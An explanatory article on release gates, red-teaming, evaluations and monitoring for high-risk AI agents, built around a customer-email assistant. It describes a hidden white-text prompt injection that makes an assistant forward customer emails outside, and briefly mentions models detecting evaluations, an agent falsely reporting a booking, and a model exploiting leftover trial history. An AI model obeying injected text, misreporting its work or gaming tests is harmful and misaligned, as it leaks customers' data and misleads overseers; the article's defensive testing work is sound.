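# Release gates and recurring red-team exercises for high-risk AI systems and agents

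## What a release gate and a red-team exercise are

A release gate is a decision point that a new or changed AI system must pass before more people use it or it gains more powers. A red-team exercise is a time-limited attempt, by people or automated tools, to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the faults. Both matter most for high-risk systems, whose errors or misuse could seriously affect a person's safety, rights, livelihood or access to services. Statutory definitions of "high-risk" vary. An exercise's findings are part of the evidence considered at a gate, and much of the difficulty is judging how far to trust that evidence.

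A release gate is a decision about whether to release a new version of a system, hold it for more work, or reject it. Somebody with authority over the release should make this decision after looking at evidence. For example, a company has an email assistant that drafts replies to customers, and an employee checks and corrects each draft before sending it. The company now wants the assistant to send the replies itself. This removes a safety check, even though the language model and the customers stay the same. The employee could correct a wrong refund amount in a draft in ten seconds, but once the email is sent, the company may have to honor that amount. The new version should therefore go through a release gate first.

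With the power to send, the assistant becomes an agent: an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records, over several steps. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which gives it instructions, tools and memory, is the harness, and the harness is what turns a line of text into a message in somebody's inbox. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, makes the point that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. (Engineers also speak of an "evaluation harness", which is the machinery that runs the tests and a separate thing.)

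Some of the company's evidence will come from evaluations, which are repeatable tests that give the system tasks and score the results. One task might be an angry email from a customer who wants a refund two weeks after the deadline, with a rule for success: the reply declines the refund, mentions store credit, and goes to nobody else. Each attempt at the task is a trial. The grader, which scores the trial, can be code, another language model or a person. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done, since an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader for the email assistant should therefore check the outbox and the refund records as well as the wording. The company will also want a regression suite, a set of tests that it reruns after each change to check things the system already does correctly. Its pass rate should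 be near 100%, so a drop suggests that the latest change has broken something.

A red-teamer might instead send the assistant an ordinary complaint containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the ten most recent customer emails to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the tester has demonstrated a prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or message that an AI system wrongly obeys as an instruction. The tester records the fault as a finding. When the assistant only drafted messages, an employee would probably have noticed one addressed to a stranger.

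If things go wrong after release, the company can perform a rollback, which returns users to the previous version, where the assistant only drafts emails. This stops the assistant from sending more bad emails but doesn't undo the ones customers have already received, which is a major reason to gather evidence before the gate.

### Why ordinary software tests do not suffice

A typical unit test for conventional software gives code an input and compares the output with the one correct answer. If the test passes today, it should pass tomorrow unless somebody changes something. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, a study of a release gate for a marketing assistant, Maiorano (2026) argues that such tests miss the failures that matter most in production, such as subtle safety violations and claims without evidence.

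Outputs vary between runs. The assistant can answer a complaint correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the company learns little from a single pass. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then all of k trials succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials at a task. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials is about 98%. The same assistant can therefore look nearly perfect or worse than a coin toss, depending on which figure is reported. For customers who expect a right answer every time, the relevant figure is 42%.

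Correct answers are also hard to write down. There are hundreds of good replies to an angry customer, and a test that demands one exact wording will reject nearly all of them. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues attributed this difficulty to the fact that a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, whereas engineers write the behaviour of ordinary software directly in code. They compared training to compiling a program whose source is both the code and the training data. By that comparison, a reviewer who reads only the code misses part of the source. The company ends up grading replies against a written description of a good one, often with a model judge (a language model used as the grader). The judge's scores can vary too, and somebody has to compare them with those of human experts.

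The verdict at a release gate applies only to the combination of parts that the company tested. According to Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles*, a guide for firms that build on other firms' models, a change of model may also require changes to its configuration, the prompt, the logic that directs calls between components, and the data that the system retrieves to ground its answers. A prompt written for one model version may work worse with the next. Microsoft therefore advises teams to pin each tested combination together in production, and to make sure that even A/B tests don't give users an untested combination. For the email assistant, the tested combination is one model with one prompt, one set of tools and one body of company documents. If somebody rewrites the prompt's paragraph on refunds the following week, the company has test results only for the old version.

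### Evaluations, red-team exercises and monitoring

A gate can use three kinds of evidence. Evaluations measure behaviour that somebody has already thought to test, red-team exercises look for failures nobody has listed yet, and monitoring shows what happens in actual use. Companies that publish their procedures use a similar scheme. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), for example, describes using red teaming to find unknown risks, systematic measurement to determine how often known ones occur, and monitoring, user feedback and rollback after release.

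The *ARIA Program Companion Document* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives each level of testing its own purpose: model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to try to induce risks, and field testing to examine effects under regular use. In one scenario from NIST's pilot, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot (NIST, 2025). Model testers asked it a fixed list of questions, such as who a character's love interests are. Red-teamers tried to extract the endings. They could also succeed by getting the chatbot to withhold harmless information, which is a failure too, just as it would be for an email assistant to refuse every request. Field testers used the chatbot to find out about a show. This kind of field testing is only a rehearsal for monitoring, because the testers are following instructions and have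 nothing of their own at stake.

Each kind of evidence misses different things. An evaluation covers only the situations in its tasks. The company's suite might include two hundred refund requests but no email in Portuguese with someone else's invoice attached. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, observe that pre-release tests happen mostly in controlled environments, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. They also note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not. A larger suite can cover more cases like the Portuguese email, but it does not obviously help when models can detect an evaluation.

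A red-team exercise can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives a poor idea of how often the failure would occur, because the testers were trying to cause it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns red teaming to identifying failures and field testing to determining their extent in regular use. An exercise that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, since the system may be sound, or the team may have had only two days, lacked access to the tools or tried too few kinds of attack. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that practice varies so much between organisations that the label "red-teamed" does not by itself show that a model is safe and secure. Decision-makers need to know how much effort went into an exercise before they can use an empty list of findings.

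Monitoring has the advantage of showing how the assistant performs with real customers. Rao and colleagues define it as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation. Its drawback is that users encounter problems before the company learns of them. Live traffic also lacks the predefined standard for a good reply that an evaluation has, so a polite but wrong email to a customer who never complains doesn't appear in the error log. Monitoring also can't show how the assistant would respond to an attacker who hasn't appeared yet. At this gate, the company has no record of the assistant sending emails unsupervised. It does have a record of the drafting stage, including how often employees corrected a draft and what they changed, and this is probably the best evidence of ordinary performance it will get before release.

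Evaluation and red-teaming overlap in practice. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves red-team testing out of its guidance on evaluations, but notes that some of it, such as testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, can run automatically. A red-team finding can also become an evaluation. Once the red team has shown that instructions hidden in white text work, the company can write fifty emails with hidden instructions and run them before every release. The two activities differ more in purpose than in technique, since red-teaming looks for weaknesses and evaluation measures known ones.

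### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own work or offers it to customers. The company with the email assistant is both. It deploys the assistant and, in a small way, developed it, by writing the prompt and the harness around a language model that another firm almost certainly trained. The company is responsible for what the assistant sends but controls only some of the parts that determine it.

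Firms that rent models have limited control over them. Microsoft's Foundry service, for example, lets customers choose between automatic upgrades and staying on a particular model version. A customer who opts out of upgrades keeps the version it tested until Microsoft retires it, after which the deployment returns errors. For OpenAI's models, customers get at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. Pinning a version gives the deployer time to test the next one, but the deployer cannot keep the old one indefinitely. Deployers also have limited visibility. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues described vendors who release features faster than customers can arrange to monitor them, and outside applications whose handling of data they could not see.

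The deployer does know how the system will be used. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* notes that the same tool can carry very different risks in different settings, and it asks deployers to define their own acceptance criteria before they put a system to work. Where the developer has already run tests, the deployer should request the methods and results and check them against those criteria. It should then obtain a documented authorisation, with reasons, from the person accountable for the system. This division of work seems right because the developer's tests may show that a model usually resists prompt injection, but they cannot show that it applies the deployer's refund policy correctly while connected to the deployer's mailbox.

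### Origins

Release gates come from software delivery, where a quality gate is a checkpoint between writing code and putting it into service. Machine-learning engineers adapted the idea before chatbots were common. A checklist by Breck and colleagues at Google has 28 tests, one of which requires an automated system to "bless" or veto a newly trained model before it handles real traffic. Others call for a small trial release and a working rollback. At about the same time, companies began to review what a system is for, as well as how well it performs. Microsoft's Aether Committee, an advisory body on AI ethics, helped form an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and develop the company's review programme for sensitive uses, according to the website of Eric Horvitz, who co-founded the committee. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* dates the office to 2018 and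 describes the change as a move from advice to enforcement.

Red teams are much older. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had teams mount mock attacks on classified computer systems. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, and in 2023 thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. The meaning has narrowed over time. Military red teams attacked a plan while there was still time to change it, but much AI red-teaming consists of typing hostile prompts into a finished model, which Majumdar and colleagues regard as a loss. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence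 red-teaming* covers both kinds, since it includes any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating the practice as a specialised branch of security red-teaming, so that testers also attack the parts of a system that are not AI. The broader version looks clearly better for the email assistant, because whether the mail server lets it write to outside addresses may matter more than how the model responds to a hidden line of text.

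## Sorting AI systems by risk and deciding who approves a release

Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, or about ten a working day. No company can hold a red-team exercise and a senior management meeting for each of that many releases, and most releases don't need them. Organisations therefore sort systems by risk first and focus most of their review effort on a few. The sorting is itself a safety decision, because a team that wrongly rates a dangerous system as low-risk may skip the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

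### From an inventory entry to a recorded decision

The process usually starts with an entry in an inventory, because nobody can review a system they don't know about. For the email assistant, the entry would list the owner, the model version, the prompt, the tools, the data the assistant can read and the people who receive its replies. An inventory also exposes risks that no single entry shows. If the assistant, a complaint-sorting tool and a fraud filter all run on the same rented model, one bad update could break all three at once. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly advises banks to assess the risk of their statistical models in aggregate as well as individually.

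Next, the product team answers a few questions. These work best when they are about facts that somebody else can check. For example, the answer to "Can the system send a message to an outside address without an employee pressing a button?" can be checked against the mail server's settings. A team with a launch date is tempted to answer no to a broader question such as "Is this system high-risk?" At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply to their system. The company has also added quality control over the results, though it gives few details.

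The answers determine a risk level. It's probably better to let the worst answer set the level than to average them, because an assistant that can delete customer records could do serious harm even if its other nine answers are reassuring.

Each risk level has a list of required evidence and a named approver. A low level might need only the regression suite and a team leader's approval, while a high one might need a red-team exercise, a small trial release and approval from an executive who has no stake in the launch date. The company should fix these lists in advance, since a team that picks its tests after seeing some results will be tempted to pick the ones it passes.

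Finally, the approver records the decision and the residual risks, which are the risks that remain after the company has taken its planned precautions. A useful entry has enough detail to check later, unlike "approved, low risk." It might read: "In testing, 3 of 600 replies promised a refund we don't owe. The head of customer service accepts this until 1 March, with a limit of $200 per refund." If problems arise after release, anyone who opens the file can see what the company knew, who accepted the risk, and whether things have become worse than that person agreed to.

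What an agent can do matters at least as much as which model it uses, so the company should ask some extra questions about agents. It should ask what the agent's account has permission to do, regardless of the prompt. A prompt injection can override the prompt, but it can't by itself give the account new access. The company should also ask which of the agent's actions it can reverse. It can restore an overwritten address from a backup, but it can't recall an email. Finally, it should ask how much of the text the agent reads can be written by outsiders, which is nearly all of it for an assistant that answers customer email.

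The risk depends on how the answers combine. The white-text attack works because the assistant reads strangers' messages, can look up other customers' emails, and can write to people outside the company. Letting the assistant open only the records of the customer who wrote in is a better fix than letting it reply only to that customer, who may be the attacker. With its access limited this way, a successful injection would expose much less data.

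### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft has had a separate review for its riskiest uses of AI since 2019. A team must report a system for Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of the following criteria, which Microsoft illustrates with examples:

- It could have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could.
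- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety-alert system in a factory could.
- It could restrict, infringe or undermine a person's human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could if it deterred people from assembling.

The word "misuse" broadens the criteria a good deal, since a team can't avoid review by pointing to the system's intended purpose.

According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the review is meant to produce requirements, which often go beyond the company's baseline. For Copilot Voice, a version of Microsoft's chatbot that users talk to, the reviewers coordinated red-teaming by internal and external teams. One worry was that the system might mimic a real person's voice, so the product team added a mechanism that blocks any audio that strays too far from the voices users can choose.

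The closest case to the email assistant is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account. None of the three criteria mentions agents, but Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified main risks including prompt injection, inaccuracy and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safety rules. The product team then required Cowork to get the user's explicit approval before each action that sends or modifies content, unless the user had already given permission in the original instructions.

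That exception could be large. A user who writes "reply to everyone who asked about the meeting" may have authorised thirty emails without reading any of them. Microsoft reports that Cowork's tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but gives no attack success rate or baseline for comparison. Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

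Microsoft also rewrote its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, during the year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes core requirements that always apply and additional ones for particular scenarios. The company now puts more emphasis on agents' identities, their permission to use tools, and monitoring of their actions.

The Standard has a Deployer Chapter for the first time. It covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other firms for its employees or for users of its websites and products. A team first checks whether its planned use is "restricted" and so can't go ahead, or "sensitive" and so goes to review. The team studies the developer's documentation and enters the intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal registry of AI assets. It then assesses the risks of its own use, including foreseeable misuse, and documents the residual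 risk and its reasons for proceeding. It also needs an incident response plan, and the people who oversee the system need a way to override or halt it. Other deployers could copy most of this process, because little of it requires access to a model's internals.

The scale of the programme is growing quickly. The nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews between July 2025 and June 2026 compare with just over 1,300 in calendar year 2024. Over the same twelve months the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, roughly a quarter of all those it has received since 2019. More than 30% of these concerned agents or autonomy in workplace software, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. (Microsoft's summary applies the 30% for agents to the 2,500 general reviews instead, so this figure deserves some caution.)

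However, Microsoft's account of its release and deployment reviews doesn't include the number of releases that reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, so it's hard to tell how much the reviews accomplished. Reviewers could complete 2,500 reviews whether they approved everything or forced changes to half of all products. Copilot Voice is evidence that reviews sometimes change a product, but Microsoft chose the example.

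The counts also can't show how many systems missed Sensitive Uses review because somebody answered an intake question wrongly. Microsoft could have experts re-rate a random sample of the releases that its software had rated low-risk, and publish how often they disagreed with the software. That rate would be more informative than the total, and a sample of 200 would be enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 10% one.

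### What the law and regulators count as high risk

The law may impose duties on a system that a company considers harmless, so the company's own criteria aren't enough. The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by purpose. According to the National Law Review's summary, its stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A second high-risk group consists of AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the stand-alone uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

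These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies with borderline systems had little official help when the amendment appeared because the European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

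US federal agencies have had stricter deadlines under the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, which applies to agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, their access to housing or credit, or their health and safety. A use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

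Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. If the agency can't inspect a vendor's model, it can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system's development then reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments before signing. The reviewer can't block a release, but the comments prevent the official from later claiming that nobody raised the problems they describe. This seems a good arrangement for organisations that don't want to give reviewers a veto.

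Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers, and can certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, which then needs to follow the practices only where practicable. Agencies need some exemption like this to try out systems, but people can still lose benefits during a pilot.

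Banks have the longest tradition of independent model review. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the supervisory letter in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with two other regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank judges a model's materiality by its purpose and by how much business depends on it, and examines more material models more rigorously. Validation, which assesses whether the model performs as expected and where its limits are, generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if it takes precautions such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

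The regulators kept the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. Standing is easy to neglect. A junior analyst may have the expertise and independence but no way to delay a launch.

 

The guidance is not enforceable, however, and the regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It covers traditional credit-scoring formulas but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators considered too novel and fast-changing. For now, US banks choose their own controls for these systems, including agents that write to customers. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to request information about such systems.

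The email assistant falls outside all of these schemes. Answering complaints about refunds isn't one of the EU's listed uses, and the company is neither a federal agency nor a bank. Letting the assistant send emails itself is the change most likely to hurt a customer, but it wouldn't change the EU category because the assistant's purpose stays the same. A tool that ranks job applicants, however, can be high-risk under EU law even if it takes no actions. A company should therefore rate a system separately on its purpose and on the actions it can take, and apply the higher rating.

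### Whether outside approval is worth the delay

Reviews take time, and there is evidence that some approval procedures achieve little. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) analysed four years of surveys by the group now called DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), with about 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. Teams that needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released software more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

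These surveys have limits. Respondents described their own organisations, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks instead of drawing a random sample. Part of the correlation could also arise because companies add approvals after bad outages. More importantly for high-risk AI, the surveys measured ordinary failures that teams notice and repair, such as a release that takes a website down, so they provide little evidence about rare, severe harms. If one release in 2,000 causes such a harm, a team that releases 100 times a year will see one about every 20 years. A survey of that team's failure rate couldn't detect whether outside review had halved the risk.

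A rough calculation shows when independent review might be worth its cost. Suppose a review costs $20,000 in staff time and delay, and halves the chance of a severe harm. If that chance is 1 in 2,000, the review is worth its cost only if the harm would cost more than $80 million. If the chance is 1 in 50, the threshold falls to $2 million. So DORA's results are a good argument against sending every change to a committee, but a weak one against independent review of a few dangerous releases. The halving is the most doubtful number, because there is little good evidence on how much harm reviewers prevent. The banking regulators, for instance, present effective challenge as sound practice without giving data on its results.

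Meta has moved towards much lighter review. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve product and feature updates before they reached billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. In some cases, such as when a project involves new risks, the team can choose to have a human review.

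Current and former employees criticised the change. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic and thought automation could cut duplicated work as long as humans checked it.

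Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's reply, unless Meta meant only minor changes within those areas. The audit results would be the best evidence either way, but Allyn and Bond don't report any.

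The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are partly social. It added that Meta changed its rules on chatbots' sexual conversations with minors only after news outlets reported on them. That episode gives more reason to distrust the rules than the automation, since a human reviewer applying the same rules might have approved the same chatbot.

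Meta's questionnaire resembles Microsoft's, and using software to route cases seems reasonable at both companies. It is more worrying that at Meta the same product team describes the risk, decides whether a human will review it, and confirms that the team has addressed it. At Microsoft, a system that meets a Sensitive Use criterion goes to reviewers whether or not the product team wants their advice. A company could keep Meta's speed for most releases and still require human review for the dangerous ones.

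### Three levels for the email assistant

The email assistant's risk level depends mostly on who can stop a bad reply. An employee has to open and send each reply if the assistant only drafts, but only has to click a button if the assistant sends after approval. After 200 emails in a day, some employees will click without reading. The company can measure this by adding deliberately wrong replies to the approval queue, blocking them from reaching customers, and counting how many get approved. If employees approve most of them, the company should give the assistant the same risk level as one that sends replies without approval.

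| | Drafts only | Sends after approval | Sends alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk level** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Who can stop a bad reply** | The employee who edits and sends it | The employee who approves it, if they read it | Nobody, once the assistant has sent it |
| **Evidence before release** | Regression suite; staff grade a sample of drafts | The same, plus proof that the software blocks unapproved sending, and the test with wrong replies | All of this, plus repeated trials, a red-team exercise that includes prompt injection, a rollback test and a small trial release |
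| **Access to customer data** | Records of the customer who wrote in | The same | The same, with a cap on any refund it can promise |
| **Approver** | Customer service team leader | Head of customer service, after reading a security reviewer's comments | An executive outside customer service, after an independent review |
| **Residual risk to record** | Employees may miss errors in fluent drafts | Employees may approve replies without reading them | Wrong promises and leaked data reach customers before anyone notices |

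## Automated gates: test suites, thresholds and the release decision

The email assistant needs a regression suite at every risk level, even when it only drafts replies. A company that edits the prompt twice a week can't have staff reread two hundred replies each time, so it automates the routine part of the decision. Software runs the suite, graders score the trials, and a rule converts the scores into a verdict. The company still has to decide which tasks to include and how much failure to allow, and a bad choice on either can make the verdict worthless.

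### Building the suite

Anthropic recommends starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and looking for them first in the checks developers already do by hand and the complaints in the support queue. This is enough early on because changes to a new agent tend to have large effects. A mature agent may need more and harder tasks. The email assistant's drafting stage is a good source of tasks, since every draft an employee corrected provides both a failure and the right answer.

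*Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes how Fullscript, a health-care company, built 36 benchmark tasks from the history of its software. Its engineers classified six months of accepted changes, gave the most weight to safety rules and recommendation logic, and raised the weight of some other work because of its risk. They also confirmed that each coding task's hidden tests failed on the old code and passed after the accepted change, because a test that already passes on the old code can't show whether an agent has fixed anything.

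Each task needs a success rule clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. "Decline the refund, offer store credit and write to nobody else" meets this standard, while "reply appropriately to this complaint" is too vague. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to show that the task is possible and the graders work. Faulty tests can distort scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because a grader rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness. A gate with a 90% threshold would have rejected the model mostly because of problems with the test.

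The suite should cover cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. If the email suite contained only refund requests that break the rules, an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score. When Anthropic tested web search, it included both questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Each trial should also start from a clean copy of the mailbox and records. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier trials.

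Tests of new abilities belong in a separate group at first, because the assistant will fail many of them. Once it can handle complaints about two orders in nearly every trial, the company can move those tasks into the regression suite to check that it still can. The company should also add a task for each production incident and for each red-team finding that software can reproduce.

### Choosing graders

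A grader can be code, a model or a person, and one task can use several. Code is fast, cheap and consistent. It can confirm that a refund is under $200 or that no email went to an outside address, but it may reject a good reply with unexpected wording. A model can judge whether a reply explains a refusal clearly, but its scores are less consistent than code's. Anthropic suggests using a separate model judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. People are the best graders of difficult cases, but they are slow and expensive. For the email assistant, it seems sensible to use code wherever a database or mail log holds the answer, a model for tone and explanation, and people to check a sample of the model's scores.

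Code can also check the whole state an agent leaves behind instead of relying on the agent's account. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks that compares the final database with the expected one. This comparison can reveal a missing refund or a duplicate one that the agent never mentioned.

Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. This is right for most tasks, but some steps are harmful even when the result is correct. An assistant that opens forty strangers' records before sending a perfect reply has breached their privacy, even though the final state is right. The gate for a high-risk system should therefore also search the log for a short list of forbidden actions.

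Code graders check only what somebody has written down. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested agents on 18 real programming tasks and found that they often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes. The code usually had inadequate tests, bad formatting or poor overall quality. The agents were from early 2025, but using a newer model doesn't expand what a test checks.

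A worked example from Anthropic shows why one task may need several checks. A coding agent at an insurer has to add logging to a claims status page. Somebody shortening the agent's instruction file removes a line against logging whole responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The edit starts the test suite automatically, and the agent now logs a whole response, including an untagged field with a customer's name and phone number. Four of the five checks pass, including the search for tagged data. The fifth looks for logged responses and fails, so the edit can't go ahead until somebody restores the line.

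This gate requires every task to pass, which becomes less likely as the suite grows. An agent that succeeds at each of 50 tasks 98% of the time will pass all 50 in only 36% of runs.

### Success once and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because customers need consistent behaviour. For the agent mentioned earlier, with a 75% chance of success per trial, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%.

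In practice nobody knows the 75%, so the company runs a task n times and counts the c successes. The estimates for that task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose the assistant succeeds in six of eight trials. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight, and 20 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate would give 42%, but this shortcut tends to overstate reliability when there are few trials. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because only two trials failed and any three must therefore include at least one success.

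The company should calculate pass^3 for each task and then average the results. If half its tasks always succeed and half succeed in 50% of trials, the overall success rate is 75%. Averaging the per-task results gives a pass^3 of 56%, whereas cubing the overall rate gives 42%. Engineers can also use the separate figures to see which half to fix.

The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 can be wide in current models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times on 31%. Many studies of agents report only a single-run success rate, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Pass@3 would be a reasonable measure if the email assistant offered an employee three drafts to choose from. Once it sends replies on its own, pass^3 is more relevant because each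 customer gets only one reply.

### Maiorano's gate for a marketing assistant

Maiorano's study of a marketing assistant gives an unusually complete record of an automated gate, with the scores and verdict for every run. The assistant combined eight specialised agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and customers were not yet using it. Each time developers merged new code into the main version, software tested the assistant on a bank of questions. The bank grew from 59 to 133 questions, though a few runs were smaller. It included ordinary requests, research over several turns, questions about features that don't exist, and attacks such as a demand for a secret access key.

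| Measure | Needed for promotion | Rollback below | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task success** | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| **Context kept during research** | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| **Response time** | Under 15 seconds | Not stated | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| **Safety tests passed** | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| **Evidence coverage** | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

Response time is the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses arrived. Evidence coverage is the share of answers needing outside information that showed some sign of citing a source. Whether the source supported the answer was not checked.

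A build gets a "rollback" if any score is below 70% of its threshold. Here the word means that the gate rejects the build, since no customer is using it yet. A smaller miss leads to a hold, and engineers then decide what to do. The published pseudocode treats a higher number as better on every measure, including response time, so it would reject a build for answering within 8 seconds. The real gate evidently worked differently, because it promoted a build that did exactly that. With the error corrected, and slow responses leading only to a hold, the rule is:

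```
for each measure except response time:
    if score < 0.70 × threshold: return ROLLBACK

for each measure except response time:
    if score < threshold: return HOLD

if response time ≥ 15 seconds: return HOLD

return PROMOTE
```

Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, 38 runs produced 36 promotions, no holds and two rollbacks. The rollbacks came in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. The median run took about seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds, so a company could run such a gate at every change. But the pseudocode runs each question only once. Three trials of the 133-question suite would take about 40 minutes, which is probably still acceptable before a release.

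Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage was the best detector of severe failures, based on an ablation that recalculates the verdicts with some measures removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 runs, while removing the safety measure changed nothing. This result was inevitable because both rejected builds failed only on evidence coverage. The study also counts a build as a severe failure largely because the full gate rejected it. The ablation therefore can't show whether customers would have noticed the missing citations, or whether any of the 36 promoted builds was bad.

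The 50% score may also come from very few tests. Maiorano doesn't give the number, but the only scores below 100% were 50%, 86% and 90%, which could come from suites of as few as two, seven and ten tests. If the first suite had two tests, a single missing citation caused each rollback, and this measure could not have triggered a hold because the only possible scores were 0%, 50% and 100%.

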